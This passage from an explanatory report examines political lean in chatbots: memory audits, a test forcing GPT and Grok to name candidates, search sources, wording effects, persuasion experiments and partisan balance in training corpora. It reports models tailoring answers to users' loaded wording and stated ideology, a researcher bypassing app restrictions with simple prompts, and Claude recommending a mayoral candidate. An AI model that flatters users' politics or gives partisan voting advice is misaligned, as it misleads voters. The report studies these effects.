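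Individual answers sometimes shifted much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs, the rating was −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, and chance alone can produce a large gap between two answers.

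The judges found open recommendations in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come mainly from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy's post.

The researchers warn that these results are preliminary and may change. Turning memory off does not make a user anonymous, because ChatGPT can often still see the person's name and approximate location. The audit therefore measures only the effect of memory, which may be smaller than the total effect of personalisation. It does not measure how far left or right the answers were to begin with.

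In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT remarks by invented people, through its memory or its custom instructions, and then asked it eight questions. The remarks never stated a political position, but ChatGPT's answers followed the views they implied. The two most similar sets of answers were those for the neutral person and for the Democrat whose remarks were in the custom instructions. This result is based on only eight questions, but it resembles the finding of Motoki and colleagues that ChatGPT's default answers matched a Democrat's.

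The memory effect may be small partly because of company policy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* randomly assigned political identities to users in 7,500 conversations with six companies' chatbots. On one harmless topic, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every chatbot went along with the user. Since they were all able to adapt, any restraint on abortion or climate change was a choice by their developers.

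### Making a model name a candidate

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, removed as much of that restraint as it could. In October 2026, it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search, whom to vote for in each midterm race. According to Bot Mutiny, the prompt continued: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

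Excluding refusals, GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on Convovo's public data. The main test covered 479 races and asked about each one three times.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
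| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

As a share of all answers, GPT chose Democrats 75% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 66% of the time.

Bot Mutiny reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so neither model was simply choosing the local favourite. These counts don't show how strong each model's preference was, because a slight, consistent preference for one party would produce the same picks as a strong one.

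### Why the app gives different answers

OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect ChatGPT, and also criticised the prompt for "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation". Convovo's results support part of this reply, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question.

The refusals reflect a policy that OpenAI has had since at least 2024. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying during that year's presidential campaign that ChatGPT had instructions to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". API users get the model without the app's instructions. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), among others, as evidence that commercial chatbots differ substantially from the models behind their APIs.

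The Princeton audit found 2 recommendations in 576 answers, which also fits OpenAI's account. That result is not directly comparable with the 97%, because the audit used a different interface and asked whom to vote for without forbidding a balanced answer. Putting Convovo's exact question to the app is a cleaner comparison, and the app refused to answer where Convovo's test had produced a name.

The underlying preference can remain even when an app refuses to recommend a candidate. Parikh later used simple prompts to get around the apps' restrictions, and Bot Mutiny reports that the resulting recommendations largely matched the API results. Ordinary users may sometimes get a recommendation without trying to get around the restrictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for well-regarded progressive sources and help with strategic voting in the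 Los Angeles mayoral race. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

Most people don't ask chatbots overtly political questions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found political content in 3.3% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. If that share held for all ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's estimate that under 0.01% of all responses show political bias would amount to under about 0.3% of political responses. Parikh argues that a lean could still matter in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues are most important in an election.

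### What the models find online

Online writing can also affect an answer through web search. The model writes search queries, receives a list of pages, selects some of them and composes an answer with their text as input. An article published that morning can therefore influence the reply even though it was never in the training data.

In Convovo's test, Grok and GPT retrieved very different material. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's results included posts on X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok also retrieved nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. Search therefore gives a model a selection from the internet, and that selection may partly depend on business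 agreements.

The models' queries also differed. GPT more often searched for the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for material to justify a lean they already had, in which case the one-sided sources would result from the lean rather than cause it.

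Turning search off is a way to test this. In a sample of 30 races without it, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, picked a Republican in one and declined to choose in the other five. Grok refused in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the remaining three. The larger run that 林 describes shows a similar contrast, with Grok refusing all three times in 441 of 479 races and GPT in 43.

Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is "in the weights", the numbers set during training, while Grok's comes from its searches. The first conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't identify which stage of training is responsible, since both pretraining and assistant training change the weights. The second is less secure because the version without search also gave the models the candidates' names, so search wasn't the only difference. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text)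 that the researchers had not written and could not read. These may have been instructions that affected what Grok searched for.

An open-ended question produced a different mix of sources. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races for 18 days before the election, and collected more than 15,750 answers. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. The news outlet GPT cited most was the Associated Press. Grok cited the New York Times most, although it had used conservative sources in the other test. The sources may differ because models look for endorsements and voter guides when asked for a decision, but for news when asked an open question.

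Most pairs of models shared fewer than one in ten sources when they answered the same question on the same day. If search were the main cause of the left lean in so many companies' models, their sources would probably overlap more, or at least have a similar slant. Many tests that found the lean used models without web access.

Search can still create a slant of its own. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's Lower House election in February 2026. When invented voters held left-leaning positions, five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though Japan has other parties on the left. The researchers attribute the results to which sources the models could access. A party that puts more material online that models can access could gain recommendations even if no model is biased towards it.

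### The political wording of a question

Users also use political language in their questions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the answer. They asked ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, about ten disputed topics, with questions set in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one experiment they changed only the politically loaded terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants".

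Every model's answers moved toward the side that uses the term. Averaged over all the models and both multiple-choice and free-text answers, responses to the two wordings differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The seven models with public weights switched sides altogether in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of the closed models' reversals, switching sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. In free text, the closed models switched sides in an average of 1.2% of pairs.

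Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points. For instance, one question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, and another its contribution to economic growth. A model that treats both claims as true will answer the two questions differently, even if its position on policy stays the same. Loaded terms have the same problem to a lesser degree, because one side disputes the description "illegal".

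In the last experiment, the researchers kept the survey questions fixed and added a short biography of the user. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. Stated ideology mattered much more. GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberals and to conservatives differed by 0.68 points, or 17% of the scale's range. In the Princeton audit, memory would separate a typical Democrat's answers from a typical Republican's by only about 3% of the scale, if it affected both parties equally. The two scales measure different things, but a declared ideology in a multiple-choice test seems to have much more influence than ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

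The effect of loaded terms partly supports the bundling version of the online-discourse hypothesis, in which a model learns which words and positions occur together. Bundling also predicts that language about one issue will affect answers about another, but each term concerned the same issue as the question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that training text could explain the effect of terminology, and that preference training could explain the effect of a user's stated ideology, since raters may reward agreement. Their experiment cannot separate these causes.

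Because the models mimic the slant of a user's wording, a conservative who writes in conservative terms may get answers further to the right than a neutrally worded audit would record. However, the shift was uneven. Compared with their answers to neutral survey questions, the models moved 0.74 points when the wording came from the side that liberals tend to favour, but only 0.23 points when it came from the other side.

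### Whether slanted answers change opinions

Several experiments have found that chatbots can change political views. The blog post *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT* describes one by Jillian Fisher (University of Washington) and others, in which people talked to partisan models. Democrats who used a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions, especially if nobody had told them about the bias.

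DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of a warning directly. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each person discussed the belief over three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful.

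Before the conversation, one group saw no message. A second read about biases in AI that favoured neither party. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources from the party they opposed. One of these two also saw a photograph of Sam Altman beside a politician from that party, to strengthen the message.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% with the stronger warning. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion significantly more than the message about bias in general, so it mattered that the bias seemed to favour the other side.

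The transcripts suggest how this happened. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as participants defending their own party's side. The warnings weakened persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between them.

In both experiments, the chatbot was either deliberately biased or instructed to persuade, so the results do not show how much opinion would shift after an answer that gave one side a shorter paragraph, or after the small changes that memory produced in the Princeton audit. But they do show that an accusation of bias, accurate or not, can reduce a chatbot's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that the training data favoured Republican sources and told Republicans the opposite, and both groups became harder to persuade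 of a view that most economists share.

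## Political writing online and in training data

DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some of their participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. Whether such data favours one side depends partly on who writes about politics in public and which of that writing a developer keeps.

### A small group writes most of it

Few Americans often write about politics online. Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media* reports a June 2025 poll of 1,000 adults, in which 8% said they often discuss politics on social media and 33% occasionally. AllSides' *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* (2021) reports a similar result from a September 2020 Pew Research Center survey, in which 9% of social media users often posted about political or social issues.

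The most politically active people also differ from everyone else. Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, sorted 5,393 US adults into four groups by 19 kinds of participation, such as voting, volunteering and following the news. The most politically active group makes up 9% of adults. Its members have more education and higher incomes than the average American. In this group, 57% lean toward the Democrats and 41% toward the Republicans, and those on both sides are more likely than others in their party to call themselves very liberal or very conservative.

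Another 31% of adults follow the news but mostly stay out of politics. When they react to news online, they tend to like a post or discuss it in a private chat. They are younger than the other groups and more likely to be moderate than the politically active groups. Likes and private messages leave no public text for companies to collect, so web pages contain little of what these people think.

The most detailed record of who writes political posts is Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), which combined a survey of 2,427 American Twitter users with the 1.1 million tweets they posted in the year around the 2018 midterms. One-tenth of the users wrote 97% of the tweets about national politics. Most of these tweets came from people with strong views of President Trump, especially his opponents.

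| View of Trump | Share of US public | Share of Twitter users | Share of political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 25% |

Trump's strong opponents wrote 2.9 times as many political tweets as his strong supporters, although the supporters on Twitter wrote more per person. If both groups had joined Twitter in proportion to their share of the public and tweeted at the same rates, the ratio would have been about 1.3 to 1. Most of the imbalance therefore arose because opponents were more likely to use Twitter.

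Committed partisans also wrote about politics more than moderates did. Among Republicans, 25% of conservatives' tweets mentioned national politics, compared with 9% of others' tweets. Among Democrats, the figures were 17% for liberals and 5% for others. Pew has found a similar pattern when dividing Americans into nine political types. Deseret News' *Politics is actually a lot more moderate than social media makes it seem* reports that the types at both ends of the political spectrum were the most likely to support a candidate on social media.

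The partisan balance may have changed since 2019. In a 2025 survey by Morning Consult, a polling company, men, millennials and Republicans were the only groups in which more people said they were posting more often than less often. The question covered all posts, not just political ones. A corpus of web pages from many years would also reflect such a change slowly.

### Tone, platforms and reference works

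People who post about politics online are angrier than the general public, and readers think they are even angrier than they are. In Pew's Twitter data, 51% of Republicans who tweeted about politics gave Democrats a very cold rating, compared with about a third of those who didn't. When the social psychologist William Brady asked people how outraged they had felt while writing their tweets, they reported less outrage than other people inferred from reading them. A language model learns from the words alone, so it too may pick up a harsher tone than the writers intended.

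Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* that social media therefore produces norms that are often more extreme than those offline. In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025) describe the gap between the few who write and the many who read as a consistent finding across periods, platforms and cultures. Iyer (2025) explains in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* that Oswald, Schulz and colleagues warn that this gap misleads researchers as well as ordinary users, because both infer public opinion from what they can see. A model trained to predict posts learns from the same unrepresentative sample.

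A small share of users producing most of the content does not by itself create a partisan lean. On TikTok, the most active quarter of American adult users post 98% of the public videos, according to Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users are responsible for most of the platform's content* (2024), but Pew found no significant partisan difference in who had posted. In a four-week experiment on Reddit, 520 participants discussed 20 political issues in six private communities, according to SynoSys (2025), a group that took part in the research. The most prolific commenters tended to be male and very interested in politics, as Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) report in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions*.

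Political writing also appears in places that aren't about politics. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) concludes that occasional political posts on non-political pages make up a major share of the political content that users could see. A developer could not remove politics from a corpus just by blocking political sites.

News sites and Wikipedia have even fewer writers. Journalists and invited commentators write nearly everything on a news site except readers' comments. On Wikipedia, 1% of users write 77% of the entries, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. These writers work under editorial rules that favour sources and a restrained tone, so their text is much closer to ChatGPT's usual style than an angry tweet is.

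### What reaches a training corpus

OpenAI and other developers filter the web pages they collect and add books, academic papers and code, so a site's share of the training data has little to do with its popularity. According to Pew figures in PRSA's *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026), 71% of American adults use Facebook, 26% use Reddit and 21% use X. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* lists the sources for seven open model families. Only Falcon2 has Reddit as a separate source, and none has Facebook or X.

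Tanise Ceron of Bocconi University and colleagues wrote that study in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Much of it concerns OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has released both the models and the data for every stage of their training, something OpenAI has never done for ChatGPT.

OLMo 2 went through two phases of pretraining. The first took 90% of the computation and used Dolma, a broad collection of mostly web text. The second used Dolmino, a smaller, more strictly filtered collection. OLMo 2's assistant training used separate datasets for supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

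Most of this text is unrelated to politics. For the revised study, Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 documents that their classifiers had labelled neutral by topic. The largest groups included casual conversation, Python programming, arithmetic and cancer research. A group on government and elections contained 658 documents, or about 2%.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Dolma is too large to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling. A program reads the whole collection once and keeps a fixed number of documents, sometimes replacing one it has kept with a new one. With a sample of 200,000, the millionth document has a 20% chance of getting in, and later documents have a lower chance. Every document ends up with the same chance of being in the final sample. The researchers left out code and non-English documents.

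Language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its vocabulary, its policy positions and what it emphasised or omitted. "Neutral" includes everything with no clear political lean, from a recipe to a balanced news report. The first version of the study used Llama 3.3. These were its results for OLMo 2:

| Data | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
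|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (pretraining) | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino (end of pretraining) | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Preference training | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

For the revised version, the researchers studied the newer OLMo 3 data and two other pretraining corpora, RefinedWeb and the Pile, and changed the classifiers to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. If one classifier labeled a document left- or right-leaning and the other labeled it neutral, the researchers used the political label. If the two labels were on opposite sides, they used Gemma's. The ratios were lower, at 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the pretraining corpora, and about 6.3 and 4.5 in the two assistant-training sets.

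Both versions report more left-leaning than right-leaning text in every dataset, with a larger imbalance in the assistant-training data than in the pretraining data. But the assistant-training sets contain little political text. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, 242 of 193,447 documents, or about one in 800, are right-leaning. A company could change that ratio considerably by adding a few thousand conversations, whereas changing the balance in the pretraining data would take a vast amount of text.

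These figures count documents, not words. A 5,000-word essay and a 100-word comment each count once, although the essay gives the model fifty times as much text to learn from. If right-leaning documents were longer on average, the imbalance in words would be smaller than the imbalance in documents.

### How reliable are the labels?

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifiers on news articles from 110 American outlets. Two experts had rated each article from very left to very right, and a third person settled their disagreements. Qwen identified 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, while Gemma identified 50% and 68%. Both missed left-leaning articles more often, usually by labeling them neutral. If they made the same mistakes on the training data, the true imbalance would be larger than reported.

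False alarms are harder to assess. In the Dolma sample, Llama labelled 17,434 documents as political and about 282,000 as neutral. If it wrongly labelled just 1% of the nonpolitical documents as political, those errors would make up about 16% of the political labels. On the news test, Qwen mislabelled about 10% of the neutral articles. The rate in a corpus is probably far lower, because a recipe is much easier to recognise as neutral than a report on Congress, but the news test doesn't measure it.

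The instructions to the classifiers also list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, which is questionable because "estate tax" is the tax's ordinary legal name. A classifier that followed the list strictly could count a neutral guide to inheritance law as slightly left-wing.

The researchers also checked which news outlets the documents came from. They used the experts' ratings of each outlet's articles to class 74 outlets as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 85.9% of the politically labelled documents from the 94 outlets in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in OLMo 3's Dolma and 79.9% in its Dolmino.

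This adds less support than it seems to, because left-leaning outlets make up 79% of the list. A corpus that took the same number of political documents from every outlet would already produce a figure close to these. The check also counts only documents the classifiers had given a political label, so it isn't independent of the classifiers. It does show that the three corpora are at least as imbalanced as the list of outlets, but not whether the list represents the American press.

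### Newspapers on one side, blogs on the other

The first version of the study also traced the political documents to their source websites. Blogs were the largest source overall, led by BlogSpot and WordPress. But among the 25 biggest sources, the types of site differed between the two sides.

| Share of political documents | Dolma, left | Dolma, right | Dolmino, left | Dolmino, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
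| Blogs | 12% | 17% | 7% | 21% |
| Highly ranked news outlets | 11% | 7% | 14% | 1% |

The Guardian and HuffPost supplied the most left-leaning text, and The New York Times and The Washington Post supplied less. Dolma's right-leaning text included some articles from National Review, The Telegraph and The Spectator, but more came from online communities and newer sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall. In Dolmino, Townhall was less prominent than two Christian fundamentalist sites, the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia. Wikipedia was a notable source of Dolmino's left-leaning text.

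The stricter filtering did not reduce the share of right-leaning documents, which was about 1.5% in Dolma and 1.7% in Dolmino, but it left almost no right-leaning text from established news outlets. In the last phase of pretraining, OLMo 2 therefore learned left-wing arguments partly from newspapers and an encyclopedia, and right-wing arguments mostly from blogs.

In Dolmino, the left is better represented in newspaper and reference writing than in the corpus as a whole, which supports the educated-writer version of the online-discourse hypothesis. But the source counts do not show that a model connects that style of writing with left-wing politics.

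The two sides also argue differently about the same subjects. When Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise groups of documents on climate change, the right-leaning ones stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and doubts about rapid regulation, while the left-leaning ones stressed urgency, scientific authority and fairness. On Christianity, the right-leaning documents defended biblical authority, while the left-leaning ones criticised abuses by churches and called for reform or inclusion. A model could learn from this which arguments go together, as in the bundling version of the hypothesis. The assistant-training sets had more documents on subjects such as gender equality, inclusive education and limits on hate speech, where the text often prescribes how people should behave.

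### Eight policy issues

A count of left-leaning documents does not reveal which policies they favour. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another classifier record whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies, and calculated:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The scores below are calculated from the published counts for OLMo 2's data. A score of +1 means that every document with a position supported the policy, and −1 means that every one opposed it. On environmental protection, 1,513 Dolma documents were in favour and 376 against, so the score is (1,513 − 376) / (1,513 + 376), or about +0.60.

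| Policy | Dolma | Preference-training data |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | +0.60 | +0.89 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | +0.58 | +0.85 |
| Larger welfare state | +0.53 | +0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.23 | +0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.36 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | −0.56 | −0.78 |

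Ceron and colleagues treat support for the first four policies and opposition to the last four as left-wing. By that standard, Dolma leans left on all eight, though only slightly on law and order and on migration. The simplest version of the online-discourse hypothesis predicts this left lean. The environmental score is also compatible with the expert-consensus explanation, because a document that calls for lower emissions on scientific grounds counts as left-wing here.

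The researchers measured the models' positions using policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. In the first version of the study, the OLMo 2 models supported the first four policies in the table, opposed the last three and were neutral on law and order, the issue on which the documents were most evenly divided.

Across the eight issues, the models' scores closely followed those of their training data. In the revised version, the correlation averaged 0.88 over the pairs of models and corpora. The weakest correlation was 0.66, for Pythia, which was trained on the Pile. It was not statistically significant, because with only eight issues a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual test.

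### What the correlation can and cannot show

Like ChatGPT's correlation with the average Democrat, this one does not measure how strong the lean is. Suppose that positive numbers mean left-wing and negative numbers right-wing. The documents in a corpus score 0.6 on the environment, 0.4 on taxes and 0.2 on migration. Two models learn from it:

| | Environment | Taxes | Migration | Correlation with corpus |
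|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1 |

Model A is 0.3 points further left than the corpus on every issue, and Model B is 0.5 points further right. Both correlate perfectly with the corpus because a constant shift leaves the correlation unchanged, although Model B takes the right-wing side on two of the three issues. A perfect correlation on this scale would therefore explain why a model is further left on one issue than on another, but not how far left it is overall.

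Another problem is that the study's scores measure support and opposition rather than left and right. A shift to the left raises the scores for four policies and lowers them for the other four. Scores from two left-leaning sources will therefore correlate strongly even if the sources lean furthest left on different issues.

A hypothetical model shows how large this effect is. Suppose its answers take the left-wing side on every issue equally strongly, so that it scores +1 on the first four policies in the table and −1 on the last four. These scores don't reflect whether the documents on an issue are lopsided or nearly balanced, yet their correlation with Dolma's scores is 0.93, higher than the real models' average.

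The correlation of 0.88 is therefore good evidence that the models and their data lean the same way, since a model that leaned right on most issues would have had a negative correlation. It is much weaker evidence that the models learned their position on each issue from the balance of documents on that issue. A better test would be to recode all eight scores so that positive always means left-wing, and check whether the models and data still correlate.

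The correlation also cannot show which stage of training matters. In the first version, it was 0.88 between Dolma and the base model and 0.93 between the preference-training data and the model trained on it. Because the figure rose so little, Ceron and colleagues suggested that pretraining had already produced most of the lean. But the table's scores for Dolma and the preference-training data correlate at 0.99, so a model that matches one will almost inevitably match the other. The four pretraining corpora in the revised version are nearly as similar, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.997.

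### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people as well as with documents. It uses a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents for each. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. 77% of Republicans agreed with the Court's ruling that they could not, compared with 29% of Democrats.

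The researchers put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-4o. They worded each question in six ways and asked each version five times. A model that sided with the Court in 24 of its 30 answers had a support rate of 80%. This test is again a forced choice, but its results are averaged over several wordings.

They then searched five pretraining corpora for documents about each case, using keywords and the names of the parties. For a case on execution by lethal injection, the keywords included "lethal injection" and "capital punishment". Llama 3 70B rated each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5, and they took the average rating as the corpus's position on the case. Some cases had far fewer usable documents than others. In Dolma, there were only 57 for a case about police entering private property, compared with 2,005 for a case about immigrants who had arrived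 as children.

Across the 32 cases, the two OLMo models' support rates correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57. Most models did not correlate significantly with the survey respondents, whether all Americans, Democrats or Republicans. GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched Dolma and two similar corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR, significantly more closely than they matched any of the human groups.

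To establish that, Xu and colleagues used the Williams test. A model's correlations with Dolma and with Democrats depend on the same 32 answers, so an unusual answer affects both, and the test accounts for this overlap. For Llama 3 70B, the test could not distinguish the correlation with RedPajama (0.53) from the correlation with Democrats (0.48), so that model may resemble Democrats as much as it resembles its data.

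BLOOMZ and T0 were also exceptions. BLOOMZ, which was trained on many languages, did not match the English corpora, and T0 correlated significantly only with the general public. Even the highest correlation, 0.63, means that the corpus accounts for only about 40% (0.63²) of the variation in the model's support from case to case.

These results avoid part of the problem with the eight policy issues. The models matched Dolma, but only Llama 3 70B also matched the Democratic respondents. If a shared left lean were the only reason for the match with Dolma, the other models should have matched those respondents too, so something more specific connected their answers to the documents.

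The method may explain part of that connection. Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models, so if its own political leaning affected how it rated ambiguous text, the ratings would resemble its own answers and those of similar models. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 between two people. The ratings were reasonable, but this bias could still have affected them.

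### Disagreement over assistant-training data

The two studies differ on assistant training data. Ceron and colleagues found that the models' positions matched it at least as well as they matched the pretraining data. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and either its fine-tuning or its preference-training data.

The most likely reason is a lack of relevant documents. Xu and colleagues searched for text on particular court cases, and found some for only 15 of the 32 cases in the fine-tuning data and 10 in the preference-training data. With 10 cases, a correlation needs to be about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed one as strong as that between OLMo and Dolma. Ceron and colleagues used broad categories such as "liberal society", for which OLMo 2's preference-training data had more than 3,000 documents with a clear position.

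Assistant training can also change how a model answers questions about court cases even if few of the training conversations are about them. A model could learn from examples about gender equality or hate speech to answer cautiously and inclusively, and then answer questions about a voting rights case the same way. Searching for documents on voting rights would not reveal this influence.

### From open models to ChatGPT

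Neither study changed the training text to see whether the model's politics changed with it, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. A third factor could produce the same match. For example, if journalists and the people who rate a chatbot's answers belong to the same educated group, both the documents and the ratings would reflect that group's views, and a model could acquire them from either. Experiments that change only the training text can separate these explanations.

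Nobody outside OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's training data. Ceron and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other models trained on similar web text, unless a company filters it very differently. The seven open model families they list support the idea that developers share sources. Four used some version of the web collection DCLM, and four used some version of another, FineWeb. However, OpenAI also has agreements with partner companies, and filtering can greatly change the mix of sources, as it did when conservative newspapers nearly disappeared from Dolmino.

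The closest available evidence comes from the Supreme Court study, in which GPT-4o's answers followed the positions in Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR more closely than those of the American public. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the model on any of the three, but the simplest explanation is that its own corpus contains much of the same web text. If so, a model can match a corpus it was not trained on, and even a close match does not identify the source of the model's politics.

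## What happens when the training text changes: further training and other languages

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that models lean the same way politically as their training documents, but a third factor could have shaped both. If models reproduce the political writing they learn from, different text should give them different politics. Researchers can test this by training a model further on text they have chosen, which gives good evidence of cause and effect but only works for models that outsiders can modify. Researchers can also ask a finished chatbot, including ChatGPT, the same questions in languages whose online politics differ, but many things besides the training text change with the language.

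### Partisan news and Reddit

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older base models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of about the same size. Three were collections of news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning), and three were collections of posts from Reddit communities (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning). The researchers trained a separate version of each model on each collection and placed every version on the Political Compass.

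Neither model can answer a questionnaire the way a chatbot can. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a short reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed with it.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models toward the libertarian left, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and news text changed it by 0.64. News text had the larger effect on the economic score, with an average change of 0.90 points against 0.61 for Reddit text. Shifts in opposite directions seem to cancel out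 in these averages, because the 6-point shift alone would otherwise make the Reddit average for the social score at least 2.

When Feng and colleagues enlarged the collections and trained RoBERTa on them more times, its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score did not approach either end of the scale. Most versions ended up further from the centre when trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 than when trained on earlier text.

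The Political Compass may exaggerate the 6-point shift. Strongly disagreeing with every statement gives a social score of about −4.4, so RoBERTa's score could have moved partly because the model became more likely to disagree with statements in general. That alone would not explain why left-wing and right-wing text generally had opposite effects.

Feng and colleagues also found that partisan text affected more than a model's answers to a political questionnaire. They trained the left-wing and right-wing versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples for each version. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 at recognising hate speech against Black people, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. The right-leaning Reddit version did best on hate speech against white people, at 86.9, but it did not fit the pattern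 completely, because it was the worst at recognising hate speech against men. On misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. Most of these differences are small.

### Film reviews and mathematics also move the score

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested whether text without any politics would change a model's score as well. They fine-tuned four small chatbots on eight datasets, which they had matched in pairs by task:

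| Task | Neutral dataset | Political dataset |
|---|---|---|
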